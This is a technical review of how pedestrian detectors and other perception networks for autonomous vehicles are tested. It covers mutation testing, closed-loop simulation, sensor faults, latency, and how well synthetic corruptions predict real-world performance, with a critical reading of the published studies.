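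Neural networks complicate the definition of "killed". Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the images, so two networks trained with the same correct program give different answers on some pictures. A different answer from the faulty version may therefore be due to chance rather than the fault, so researchers train both versions several times. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, trained every version five times and calculated a *killing probability* for each test input, which is the share of the five pairs in which the original network was right and the faulty one wrong. A probability of 0.2 means one pair out of five, which could easily happen without any fault. The maker can check this by calculating the same share for pairs of correct networks.

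### Tests of three robot systems

*UAMTERS*, the 2026 study by Lu and colleagues, avoids retraining by switching off random neurons in a finished network while it runs. The researchers tried this on detectors used to remove stickers from laptops, find screws for taking laptops apart, and detect faces. They report seven detectors, but their tables list eight. For each detector they made 54 faulty versions, 9 that switch off single neurons at different rates and 45 that switch off whole blocks. They ran each version repeatedly and counted it as killed if, on at least one image, it missed objects or detected extra ones more often than chance would explain.

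This usual way of scoring was too coarse. For both face detectors, all three test sets killed every faulty version, scoring 100%, because one affected image is enough to kill a version. So Lu and colleagues also calculated the share of individual objects that the faulty versions lost. For one detector, that share was 50% on images with one to three faces, 32% on images with four to nine, and 19% on more crowded ones. They conclude that object-level scores are better at distinguishing good test sets from poor ones, and that images with few faces make the most effective test.

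The evidence only partly supports the first conclusion. The new scores differ between test sets, but the study has no independent measure of which set is better, such as how many real faults each one finds. The share of lost objects may measure how fragile the detections in those images are. The ranking also depends on the detector. For four of the five sticker detectors, one of the two sets of AI-generated pictures caused the largest share of lost stickers. For the fifth, real photographs caused a 27% loss and both generated sets 5%.

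The screw-finding robot is a more persuasive case. None of the 54 faulty versions lost screws often enough to count as killed on 25 images in normal lighting, but all of them did on 125 overexposed and underexposed images. The second set gave more chances to kill a faulty version because it had five times as many images, but the share of lost screws also rose, from 0.0% in normal lighting to 0.6% with bad exposure. A maker who tests only in good light could apparently overlook a damaged detector.

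A score that covers only the objects a detector still finds can hide damage. As Lu and colleagues switched off more neurons, most scores showed more damage, as expected, but for the face detectors, one measure of how far the boxes scattered showed less. That measure covers only faces that the faulty version still finds, and the researchers suggest that the difficult faces had dropped out of it. The delivery vehicle's maker could be misled in the same way if it measured the accuracy of boxes in fog without counting the pedestrians the detector no longer finds.

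### Faults in the messages of a driving system

Deliberately breaking the detector shows whether the tests fail when it gets worse. *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) proposes planting faults in the messages that the parts of a driving system send each other. A tester might delete a pedestrian from the detector's output for one second, shift a pedestrian's position, or add one who isn't there. Shin would derive these faults from a hazard analysis, so that each corresponds to a known way of causing harm, and run them in a driving simulator.

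He calls a fault *weakly killed* if it changes the steering, throttle or brakes but leads to no safety violation, and *strongly killed* if it leads to a violation that the original system avoided. Suppose a fault hides a pedestrian from the delivery vehicle for one second. If she is 40 metres away when the fault begins, the vehicle is still almost 32 metres from her when she reappears. It brakes later than usual but stops in time, so the fault is weakly killed. If she is 20 metres away, fewer than 12 metres remain and the vehicle needs 13 to stop, so the fault is strongly killed.

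If no test even weakly kills a fault, Shin suggests treating it as equivalent, on the grounds that the system's safety mechanisms have absorbed it. This rule could hide the gaps that the method is meant to find. If none of the maker's scenarios has a pedestrian in the road, deleting pedestrians changes nothing, and the maker would dismiss a deadly fault as harmless. Shin also acknowledges that two simulator runs of the same scenario can differ slightly, so small changes in steering may be mistaken for effects of the fault. The paper is a proposal without experiments, and nobody has shown that tests that catch such message faults also catch real ones.

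### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

In ordinary software, several studies have found that tests that kill planted faults also tend to detect real bugs, including one based on production code at Google. Ahmed and colleagues examined whether this is true of neural networks. They collected 86 real faults from public collections, including unsuitable activation functions, badly chosen learning rates and errors in the training data. They repaired each fault, or used an existing repair, planted artificial faults in the repaired version, and compared which test inputs exposed the real and the artificial ones. For each test input $t$, let $K_M(t)$ be the killing probability of the planted fault and $K_F(t)$ that of the real one:

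$$\text{coupling} = \frac{\sum_t \min(K_M(t), K_F(t))}{\sum_t K_M(t)}, \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_t \min(K_M(t), K_F(t))}{\sum_t \max(K_M(t), K_F(t))}$$

With three test inputs, the planted fault might have killing probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and the real fault 0.6, 0.4 and 1. Coupling is then 1.0/1.2, or 0.83, because most inputs that expose the planted fault also expose the real one. Overlap is 1.0/2.2, or 0.45, because the third input always exposes the real fault but never the planted one.

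Faults planted before training, in the data or the training program, resembled the real ones more closely than faults planted in a finished network. They had the highest typical coupling for 56 of the 86 real faults and the highest overlap for 64. Ahmed and colleagues counted ties in their favor, which raises these counts slightly, but there was also a clear difference in a statistical test that doesn't depend on the ties. Because each of these faults requires new training, they take far more computing time than altering a finished network, 60 to 150 times as much according to earlier studies.

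Even faults planted before training, the better kind, only roughly imitate real ones. For most types, typical coupling was between 0.5 and 0.6 and overlap between 0.15 and 0.25. Both were lower for real faults in the training data, such as missing or duplicated entries. All 86 faults concern classification, so the figures could be different for a pedestrian detector.

Ahmed and colleagues didn't test the method in *UAMTERS*, which alters finished networks, but they did test a fairly similar one, blocking neurons permanently, and it did about as well as the weakest faults planted before training. Planted faults are therefore more useful for finding gaps in the delivery vehicle's tests than for proving that there are none. Surviving faults, such as the one at the left edge of the image, give the maker something specific to fix, but a score of 94% doesn't mean that the tests would catch 94%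 of real faults. The maker can better estimate the share of real faults caught by reintroducing bugs that its developers have already fixed and counting how many the tests detect.

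## From perception errors to failures of the whole system

Hiding a pedestrian from the invented delivery vehicle for one second was harmless at 40 metres but not at 20, although the detector's score would be the same in both cases. To find out which errors cause harm, testers have to run the detector together with the planning and steering software and let the vehicle's movements determine what the camera records next. They nearly always run such *closed-loop* tests in a simulator, because failures on a real road are dangerous.

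### How errors disappear or build up

Some errors are harmless because the vehicle's plan doesn't depend on them. If the detector misses a man walking away on the far pavement, the vehicle does what it would have done anyway.

Other errors disappear in the *tracker*, the software that links detections from one image to the next. Suppose the delivery vehicle brakes once the detector has found a pedestrian in three of the last five images, and a woman steps into the road 20 metres ahead. The detector finds her in three of the first nine images, a recall of 0.33, but the stopping margin depends on which three. If it finds her in the first, third and fifth images, the vehicle begins its stop with 3.8 metres to spare. If it finds her only in the last three, about half a metre is left. One more miss before those three would make the vehicle stop too late.

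Small errors can also build up. If a steering error leaves a vehicle pointing 1 degree to the left of its lane at 30 km/h, it drifts 15 centimetres in the first second and 73 centimetres in five seconds unless something corrects it. As it drifts, the camera's view of the road changes to one the network may never have trained on. Feedback can also help. A vehicle that slows to half its speed after one doubtful detection captures twice as many images over the same stretch of road, so it has more chances to find the pedestrian.

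### Recorded images against closed-loop tests

Tests on recorded images, such as those in DeepTest, can't reproduce this feedback.

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, tested three public networks that turn camera images directly into steering angles. They measured the steering error on stored image sequences and used a commercial driving simulator to check whether the car broke a safety requirement. The two tests often gave different results. All the large errors on stored images corresponded to severe violations in the simulator, but many violations came from errors that had looked small on stored images and then accumulated.

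The researchers also looked for conditions under which testing on recordings could replace testing in the simulator. They found none in which the two agreed with a probability above 71%, so a good result on recordings never made it safe to skip the simulator.

Large errors always caused trouble for these networks, which is unsurprising because they controlled the steering directly. That half of the result probably doesn't apply to a pedestrian detector, because its output passes through a tracker and a planner before reaching the brakes, and these can compensate for even a large error. The other half probably does apply, because the tracker and planner can also turn many small errors into a late stop, which a test on single images would miss too.

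There is also less evidence than the number of citations suggests. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite three papers for the claim that tests on recordings are inadequate for finding system failures, but two of them are the conference and journal versions of this one study, and the third is a replication and extension by another group.

### Thirty-two mutations in two simulators

Lambertenghi and colleagues ran a large set of mutations on stored images and in closed loop, using their software library, PerturbationDrive. They found their 38 types of mutation in 20 relevant sources, after a search that returned 2,943 papers. Of the six they left out, five no longer gave valid driving images, and the sixth, zoom blur, took 96 milliseconds per image, but the faster simulator needed a new one every 33. To set the severities, they strengthened each mutation until they could no longer understand the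 scene, took the level just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps.

They applied the mutations to two systems. SegFormer, a segmentation network, assigned a class to every pixel of computer-generated street scenes. DAVE-2, a driving network, controlled the steering and throttle on ten roads in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. With five severities, that makes 50 drives per mutation in each simulator. A drive failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the severities:

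| Mutation | SegFormer, average IoU | DAVE-2, successful drives in Udacity | DAVE-2, successful drives in Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Poisson noise | 0.50 | 100% | 98% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Shifted image | Not tested | 20% | 64% |

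The table can't show that impulse noise ruins perception but hardly affects driving, while snow does the reverse. The perception results come from SegFormer, which did no steering, and the driving results come from DAVE-2, which has no segmentation step. The two networks also processed different images. Tracing a perception error into driving would require running SegFormer in a car whose planner used its output.

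The two driving columns are easier to compare, and they differ widely. Snow caused 35 failures in 50 drives in one simulator and 2 in the other. Across all the mutations, the two success rates have a correlation of only about 0.35. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the cars' physics, since Udacity moves the car through wheel friction and Donkey Car shifts its position. But they also trained DAVE-2 separately in each simulator, so the difference may come from the networks instead.

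The success rate also misses increases in speed that would worry the maker of the delivery vehicle. With Poisson noise, DAVE-2 completed all 50 drives in Udacity, but in an average of 50 seconds instead of 97. The car was driving almost twice as fast, which roughly quadruples its braking distance. There was nothing on these roads to brake for, so every drive still counted as a success.

Lambertenghi and colleagues then retrained both networks on mutated images and tested them in simulated weather. SegFormer's IoU rose from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog and from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain. DAVE-2's success rate, on a new set of roads, rose from 14% to 57% in fog, from 42% to 78% in rain and from 35% to 78% in snow. The largest reported gain, from 5% to 85% under a dark sky, is probably a misprint. The same row lists only seven failures before retraining, which gives a success rate of 50% when calculated as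 in the other rows.

Both networks also improved in clear weather, DAVE-2 from 64% to 78%. The retraining used new roads and scenes as well as mutations, and the study included no network retrained on the new roads and scenes alone. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra training. The larger gains in fog and rain suggest that the mutations helped too. However, the retrained car wandered more within its lane in most conditions.

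### Missed obstacles in Apollo

Linking a perception error to a crash more clearly requires testing one complete system. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) used Apollo 7.0, which combines cameras and lidar. The same three researchers ran the lidar test with 2-centimetre errors. Their tool, SimsV, mutates the simulated scene rather than the pixels. It adds, removes, swaps, moves or turns a pedestrian, vehicle or animal, or changes its speed. The simulator then generates matching data for both sensors, which avoids having to make fake camera images agree with fake lidar points.

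They ran 1,200 five-second rounds and compared Apollo's list of obstacles with the simulator's. In one series of 300 rounds with both sensors, the median recall was 0.6, so Apollo missed at least four obstacles in ten in half of the rounds. (The paper mistakenly gives six in ten.) Apollo's output typically included cars 80% of the time and pedestrians only 30%.

Pham and colleagues selected rounds with many errors close to the car or its path, let them run for 45 seconds, and traced the causes of any bad outcome by hand. They report 11 rounds with bad outcomes, but the cases they describe add up to 13: eight collisions, one stop for an obstacle that didn't exist, and four drives that ended in the wrong place. Neither number can be used as a failure rate, because the researchers chose the rounds that looked most dangerous.

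In one collision, Apollo turned left into a deer that it never detected. When a pedestrian of ordinary height replaced the deer, there was no collision, which is good evidence that the missed detection was the cause. In another collision, Apollo detected a pedestrian when it first planned its path, then failed to detect her in a few images and planned a new path as if she weren't there. It detected her in 45% of the images over the last four seconds, and in every image only from half a second before the impact, which is how long the delivery vehicle needs just to start braking.

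Perception was only part of the problem in the four drives that ended in the wrong place. Apollo detected a pedestrian late but slowed down in time. It then followed the pedestrian instead of waiting, and left its planned path. A better detector would have hidden this planner fault, and testing the detector alone would not have found it.

### Faulty cameras and faulty lidars

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, studied how sensor faults affect Apollo. They modelled 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults. Some are damage, such as a cracked lens or a lidar tilted by a bumpy road, and others are outside interference, such as mud, raindrops or strong light.

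The FADE method first runs each scenario without the sensor fault. If the car already breaks a safety rule, FADE discards the scenario, because the fault didn't cause that violation. Otherwise, it repeats the drive with the fault and adjusts the fault's settings step by step, keeping those that bring the car closest to a collision or furthest from its original path. A violation can be a collision, blocking another road user, speeding, running a red light, or failing to reach a destination that the car reached without the fault.

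Each fault had 100 scenarios, and Tian and colleagues repeated the whole experiment ten times. The table shows the average number of violations for faults that affect both sensors in a similar way:

| Fault | In the camera | In the lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted sensor | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Displaced sensor | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |
| Rain or snow on the sensor | 10.2 (rain), 22.6 (snow) | 85.8 |

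The most harmful camera fault, a broken lens, caused 34.2 violations, fewer than the 51 caused by the mildest lidar fault. These counts are not failure rates, because FADE searched for the worst settings, and random settings caused fewer violations.

The camera column could dangerously mislead the maker of the delivery vehicle, which has no lidar. A tilted camera did almost no harm in Apollo because the lidar still measured where everything was. Without lidar, the same tilt could make the delivery vehicle misjudge every distance. Colour faults did cause trouble in Apollo, because lidar couldn't help it read traffic lights. When a fault turned the picture reddish, Apollo read green lights as red and stopped, and when the picture turned yellowish, it took yellow lights for green and drove on.

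The researchers then tried to reproduce some of the simulated failures on a real vehicle running Apollo, with cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They covered parts of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, moved the lidar, and shone a strong torch at both sensors. On average, 60% of the selected failures recurred with the paper, 62% with the confetti, about 80% with the moved lidar and 92% with the torch. These results are encouraging, but nobody drove the scenarios that had passed in simulation, so the number of real failures the simulator missed is unknown.

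### Detections that arrive too late

All the scores so far count a correct detection the same however late it arrives. A slow detector only makes a test on stored images take longer, but a vehicle on the road keeps moving while it waits for the detector's output.

Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *ADPerf*, measured how long Apollo and another driving system, Autoware, take to find obstacles. In a sample of recorded drives, Apollo needed an average of 8 milliseconds for a camera image and 116 for a lidar scan. At its usual ten scans per second, a new one arrives every 100 milliseconds, so Apollo falls behind and skips to the newest. In these recordings the lidar produced 20 scans per second, and Apollo dropped 52.7% of them. Apollo also waits for a lidar result before it adds the camera's findings, so a slow lidar detector delays everything. (That dependence may also help explain why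 lidar faults did so much damage in FADE.)

Crowded scenes take longer to process. In Apollo, each additional detection adds about 0.8 milliseconds. The researchers therefore made mutations that increase the detector's workload, such as additional obstacles or stray points beside existing obstacles. Additional obstacles slowed Autoware's detector by an average of 11.5 milliseconds and raised its estimated share of dropped scans to 16.25%. They did not slow Apollo's detector, which was more sensitive to stray points.

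The next step in the chain, Trajectron++, predicts the paths of other road users. When the researchers removed the dropped scans from its input, the predicted paths shifted by a few tens of centimetres at most. The paper's introduction describes these deviations as significant, but its results section describes them as small and explains that the system never lost more than two scans in a row.

In a complete simulation of Autoware, the car had to travel 60 metres and change lanes, which it did in 30 seconds. After the researchers added four vehicles to the next lane, the car stopped and never moved again, even when the lane change was safe. Detection accuracy was the same in both runs, but the share of scans that took more than 100 milliseconds rose from 13.8% to 23%. According to Pham, Costa and colleagues, the tracker lost some vehicles for over a second and treated them as new when they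 reappeared. The system then had no history for these vehicles and predicted their paths poorly, so the car kept making new plans, which used still more computing time.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because adding four vehicles also makes a lane change harder for reasons unrelated to timing. A cleaner test would keep the original traffic and delay the detections. The maker of the delivery vehicle can easily do this by delaying the detector's output by 50, 100 and 200 milliseconds and checking where the vehicle stops. At 30 km/h, the vehicle travels another 83 centimetres for every 100 milliseconds of delay.

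### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

Closed-loop tests are slow, so researchers have looked for scores that work on recordings but weight errors by how much they matter for driving. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced a score that rates detections by their influence on a planner. Non-experts asked to judge errors agreed with this score significantly more often than with the usual detection scores. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) weights each error by how sensitive the car's plan is to the road user concerned, so an error about a car about to cross the planned path counts much more than one about a parked car in a side street.

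A large change of plan isn't always a costly one, however, as *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out. That paper proposes measuring the cost of the consequences instead, using the planner's own scale of good and bad outcomes. In simplified form, the cost of a perception error is

$$\Delta C = C(\hat{p}, s) - C(p, s)$$

where $s$ is the true scene, $p$ the plan that the vehicle would choose if it perceived the scene correctly, and $\hat{p}$ the plan that it chooses from the detector's output. $C$ is the cost of carrying out a plan in that scene.

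Suppose the delivery vehicle's planner assigns a penalty of 5 to any stop, 1,000 to hitting someone, and 0 to driving on safely. If the detector reports a pedestrian on an empty road, the vehicle stops when it should have driven on, and the error adds 5 − 0 = 5 to the penalty. If the detector misses a real pedestrian, the vehicle drives on when it should have stopped, and the error adds 1,000 − 5 = 995. Both errors switch the plan between driving and stopping, so a score based only on the change of plan would treat them as equal.

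These scores also reflect the planner's mistakes. If the planner ignores people on the pavement, failing to detect a child there who is about to run into the road doesn't affect the score. The maker would also have to recalculate the weights after every change to the planner, and a score from a recording still can't measure how errors build up once the vehicle leaves the recorded path. Such scores are best for sorting thousands of errors before a simulation, and the report should still include recall.

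### Choosing which findings to repeat

Simulation time limits how many findings the maker of the delivery vehicle can repeat. Ul Haq and colleagues' experiments took about 350 hours for just over 700 scenarios, or about half an hour each. At that rate, the maker could do 400 runs in a budget of 200 hours.

A workable rule is to repeat a finding from the component tests in the simulator if the error concerns someone in or near the vehicle's path within the required 20 metres and could last long enough to use up the 0.86-second margin. Findings from single images qualify if nobody knows how long the error would last. The maker should start with the findings that rank highest when severity is multiplied by how often the condition occurs. It should always simulate late, frozen or lost images, because the detector's score does not reflect them.

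This rule alone would miss the violations that Ul Haq and colleagues found when errors were small. The maker should therefore reserve perhaps 100 of the 400 runs for randomly chosen scenarios that the detector passed. If none of the 100 ends in a violation, the maker can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such scenarios would. If several do, the component test is too lenient, and the maker has to tighten it before relying on the detector's other passes.

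Developers can replay a simulated collision to find out whether the detector, the planner or the simulator caused it. A simulated safe stop shows only that the vehicle stopped in time for one pedestrian at one distance, so it doesn't excuse a failure to meet the detection requirement.

How far a safe stop in simulation can be trusted depends on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulated brakes slow the vehicle at 5 m/s² when the real ones manage 4, the simulated vehicle stops 1.7 metres before the real one would, and some cases that would be collisions on the road appear as near misses. The maker can check the braking with a few tests on a closed road. It should also run the detector on clear simulated images before adding any fog. If recall is 99% on clear recordings but 85% on clear simulated streets, many of the simulated collisions will be caused by the artificial images rather than the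 fog.

Timing needs the same check. To record neuron activity without overloading Apollo, Pham, Yang and Yang slowed their simulator to a fifth of normal speed, which gave the detector five times as long for every image. Slowing the simulator was reasonable for finding missed obstacles, but it can hide delays like those that made Autoware freeze. The maker should run its timing tests at full speed on the computer that the vehicle will carry, since a faster laboratory machine would hide delays too.

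## How well results on mutated inputs predict performance in use

The maker of the invented delivery vehicle can compare simulated brakes with real ones in an afternoon on a closed road. Comparing simulated fog with real fog takes longer, because the maker has to wait for fog. It should first decide what it wants the simulated fog to predict, since a good result could support any of three claims:

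- *Ranking*: a detector that does better than another on mutated images also does better in the real condition.
- *Size of the loss*: if simulated fog costs the detector 14 percentage points of recall, real fog of the same density costs it about 14 points too.
- *Failures*: the people whom the detector misses in simulated fog are the ones it would miss in real fog.

The maker relies on ranking when it chooses between detectors, on the size of the loss when it compares a result with the required 98%, and on the specific failures when developers decide what to fix. Most published studies examine only ranking, usually by calculating a correlation. A correlation of 1 means that results on mutated inputs, plotted against performance in use, lie exactly on a rising straight line. The line can have any upward slope and any height, so the two results can still differ.

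Suppose three detectors find 80%, 70% and 60% of pedestrians in simulated fog, and 55%, 45% and 35% in real fog. The correlation between simulated and real scores is 1, so a vehicle maker who chooses the detector with the highest simulated score also gets the best one for real fog. But every real score is 25 percentage points below the simulated one. If the maker required a detection rate of at least 60%, all three detectors would pass in simulated fog and fail in real fog.

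A test on mutated images can give the correct average miss rate even if the detector misses different kinds of people in real use. The flat fog filter hides dark jackets too well and light coats not well enough. A detector might miss 100 people in 1,000 in both simulated and real fog, but they would be mostly people in dark jackets in the simulated fog and mostly people in light coats in the real fog. The developers would then collect thousands of pictures of dark jackets, and the detector would go on missing people in light coats.

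### Fifteen corruptions against real weather

The most direct test of ranking comes from Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They took 26 segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and applied the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to the Cityscapes validation photographs. They used only severity 3, because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. They then ran the same networks on ACDC, a collection of real street photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night, and compared each network's average IoU on the two sets:

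| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Each network's worst score among the 15 corruptions predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its average score did. When two other accuracy measures replaced IoU, the overall correlations ranged from 0.688 to 0.858.

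From the correlation of 0.759, Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers "do not need to go into the wild" to photograph such conditions. Their own results for fog and night count against this. A maker that wants to know which network copes best with fog would learn little from a correlation of 0.349, even if the average over 15 corruptions is high. They acknowledge that the corruptions are not reliable for every condition, but this is hard to reconcile with their conclusion.

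The correlation for night is weak because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes pictures brighter, so the comparison is between overexposed streets and dark ones. The weak correlation has nothing to do with realism, and it doesn't show whether darkened images would predict performance at night. None of the 15 corruptions corresponds to rain.

The sample is also small. If the 26 networks were independent, the 95% range would be about −0.04 to 0.65 for the fog correlation, which could therefore be due to chance, and 0.72 to 0.94 for the snow correlation. But six of the networks are different sizes of one design (SegFormer) and five are different sizes of another, so they are not independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

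All of these figures concern ranking, so they can't tell a maker whether a detector meets a fixed requirement.

### Whether good networks are simply good at everything

Results on frosted images predict performance in real fog much better than results on synthetic fog do, which is odd because the frost corruption only overlays a picture of ice crystals on the street scene. One explanation is that much of the correlation has little to do with weather. A large modern network usually does better than a small old one on clear photographs, on frosted ones and in real fog, so almost any two tests will correlate to some extent across a mixture of strong and weak networks.

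Researchers can check this by removing the part of the correlation that performance on clean images explains. If $S$ is the synthetic score, $R$ the real score and $C$ the clean score, the *partial correlation* is

$$r_{SR\cdot C} = \frac{r_{SR} - r_{SC}\,r_{RC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SC}^2)(1-r_{RC}^2)}}$$

Agnihotri and colleagues found a correlation of 0.759 between synthetic and real scores, but they don't control for clean performance, so the corruptions may add little to what the clean score already predicts. For example, if the clean score had a correlation of 0.9 with the synthetic score and 0.8 with the real one, the partial correlation between synthetic and real scores, controlling for the clean score, would be only about 0.15. If the clean score's correlations were 0.6 and 0.5 instead, the partial correlation would be about 0.66.

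### Generated weather and forty networks

*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, 2024) includes the missing comparison. The team used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make street scenes in bad weather. They trained an add-on with Cityscapes photographs and their labels so that the generator could turn a map of road, cars and people into a matching picture. Adding a phrase such as "in snow" to the text prompt then changed the weather, and the map still supplied the correct labels. The generator needed no real bad-weather photographs from the test collections.

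They ran 40 networks trained only on Cityscapes and calculated how well two easily available scores predicted the real one. The first three columns of this table come from their study. The last repeats the result for the nearest ImageNet-C corruption, which comes from a different set of networks and so allows only a rough comparison:

| Real condition | Clean Cityscapes score | Score on generated images | Nearest ImageNet-C corruption |
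|---|---|---|---|
| Streets in India | 0.78 | 0.71 | None |
| Fog | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.349 |
| Rain | 0.64 | 0.86 | None |
| Snow | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.867 |
| Night | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.270 (brightness) |

For night, snow and rain, the generated images predicted the networks' real ranking much better than clean scores did, so general quality can't fully explain the result. For fog, the generated images were no better than clean scores, so a maker choosing between these networks for a foggy town could have used their ordinary Cityscapes scores. The high correlation for ImageNet-C's snow probably also reflects more than general quality, since the correlation for clean scores was only 0.54 in the other study.

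The correlation depends on the quality of the imitation. With a larger version of Stable Diffusion, it rose from 0.77 to 0.89 for fog and from 0.71 to 0.93 for Indian streets, but fell from 0.85 to 0.82 for snow. A physics-based fog simulator reached 0.82. About 500 generated images were enough for stable correlations.

The size of the loss is another matter. For four of the networks, Loiseau and colleagues give the average IoU in snow, in per cent:

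| Network | Clear Cityscapes photographs | Real snow | Generated snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 69.5 | 36.6 | 34.4 |
| DeepLab | 80.8 | 45.0 | 40.7 |
| SegFormer | 80.9 | 57.3 | 43.9 |
| SETR | 76.9 | 61.7 | 46.5 |

Generated snow ranks all four models in the same order as real snow, which clear photographs do not. But it exaggerates the drop in performance by different amounts for different models. SETR loses 15 points in real snow and 30 in generated snow, while DeepLab loses 36 and 40, so no fixed correction would make both estimates accurate. Generated night images overstate performance instead, with scores of roughly 20% to 50%, compared with 0% to 40% on real ones.

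An earlier version, *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023), describes testing on generated images as an initial validation step that filters out weak prototypes and complements tests on real data. It presents replacing real data as a future possibility. The correlations are good support for the more modest use, as an initial step alongside tests on real data.

### Why earlier work found almost no transfer

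In 2020, Taori and colleagues compared synthetic and natural changes in image classification. Loiseau and colleagues report that the study found little or no transfer of robustness from synthetic changes to natural ones. This result can be true alongside correlations of 0.85, although the two seem to conflict.

A correlation across many networks shows whether generally better networks stay better. Robustness transfers if improving a network on synthetic changes also improves it in real conditions, and a correlation can hide a failure to transfer. Suppose a new training method raises one network's accuracy on noisy images by 10 points but leaves its accuracy in real weather unchanged. Among 40 networks whose scores range from 30% to 80%, that one barely alters the correlation. Baek and colleagues saw a similar failure to transfer when stronger training methods added almost six points on ImageNet-C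 and none on real photographs.

The natural changes also differ. A program can imitate snow on a familiar street, but a different country has different vehicles, signs and buildings. That may be why scores on the standard generated images were slightly worse predictors of performance in India than scores on clean images. Naming the object in a photograph is also a different task from classifying every pixel of a street scene, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

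If a correlation was measured on networks that never trained on a set of mutations, it no longer applies to a network that did. This is another reason for the maker to hold some mutations back from training.

### Newer comparisons and other sensors

Recent studies suggest that systems' rankings on mutated inputs often carry over to real use, with some striking exceptions. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) compared four systems that detect road debris in drone images. They ranked in the same order on real and synthetic images, with the best system clearly ahead on both, but the other three were too close to rank with confidence. All four scored lower on the synthetic images, so the benchmark showed which system was best but not how well it would score on real images.

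*GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tests models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. Gemma 4-31B beat Cosmos-Reason2-32B by 3.4 to 7.0 points in all four synthetic driving conditions, but trailed it by 5.2 to 7.4 points in the four corresponding real ones. A manufacturer choosing between the two by their synthetic scores would have picked the model that did worse in real conditions all four times, though these models are very different from a pedestrian detector.

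How realistic a mutation looks is a poor guide to whether it affects a network as real conditions would. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov et al., 2026) compared four ways of adding rain to Cityscapes photographs, including its own. It tested three segmentation networks on the altered photographs, with real rain from ACDC as the reference. One older method lowered the networks' scores far too much, and two others left them close to their clear-weather level. Yet people rated one of those two milder methods almost as realistic as the paper's own, giving 60% of its pictures one of the top two marks, against 61%. The paper's own method came close to the real result for one network but was harsher than real rain for the other two. Reflections on the wet road lowered scores more than streaks alone, so a rain mutation for the delivery vehicle should probably include them.

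Automatic judges don't settle whether generated images are realistic. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), a panel of vision-language models accepted 92.5% of the snow scenes from two generators and 91.7% of real ones. But the generated images were much further from real bad-weather images than other real images were, as measured by an image network's internal features. Part of that gap may exist because the generated and real images showed different street scenes.

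For lidar and radar, the evidence is thinner. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R-Bench*, drove a car with a camera, a lidar and two radars around Beijing in snow, fog and strong light. They trained networks on clean recordings and compared their results in the real conditions with those on simulated versions. These are some of the average precisions for cars, in per cent:

| Sensor and condition | Real | Simulated, by method |
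|---|---|---|
| Camera, fog | 7.9 | 22.7 to 30.6 |
| Camera, light snow | 25.2 | 21.8 to 31.4 |
| Lidar, light snow | 54.1 | 15.1 to 33.2 |
| Lidar, moderate snow | 58.2 | 18.6 to 33.2 |
| Camera and lidar, strong light | 32.0 | 31.3 to 34.2 |

(The camera rows omit one method that gives 38.8 in every condition, presumably because it leaves the images unaltered.)

Simulated fog seems far too mild for the camera, and simulated snow far too harsh for the lidar. But the lidar network did better in moderate snow than in light snow, which is not a plausible effect of snow. The real and simulated recordings show different streets and traffic, and those differences may affect the results more than the weather does. Some rows of figures also appear again under a different method and training set, so the tables may contain copying errors. Wang, Yang and colleagues count a simulation as good if its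 result is within 30% of the real one, so a simulated recall of 78% would count as a good prediction of a real recall of 60%.

*Failure or Drift?* (2026) uses a different standard for software that tracks a camera's position while building a map. It judges synthetic corruptions by whether they cause the same kinds of failure and rank methods in the same order as real ones. It doesn't expect equal errors, because small errors build up from image to image. This standard is sensible for comparing methods, but a ranking can't show whether the delivery vehicle finds the required 98% of pedestrians.

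### What the makers of NRTK claim for it

The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) is unusual in having a public list of what its developers have and haven't checked. According to NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026), as of February 2026 they had verified that the mutations calculate what they should, give the same output every time, reject impossible settings and work with other test software. Independent validation, comparisons with real degraded images and checks of operational realism were still in progress.

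The developers recommend the toolkit for early screening, finding possible weaknesses, and comparing the robustness of models. They call it unsuitable as the only source of validation, for regulatory certification, or for precise predictions of real-world performance. This advice fits the published evidence fairly well, because there is more support for using mutated inputs to rank models than to predict how much performance they will lose. But the recommendation to compare models goes beyond the developers' own evidence, because they had not finished the comparisons with real images that would support it.

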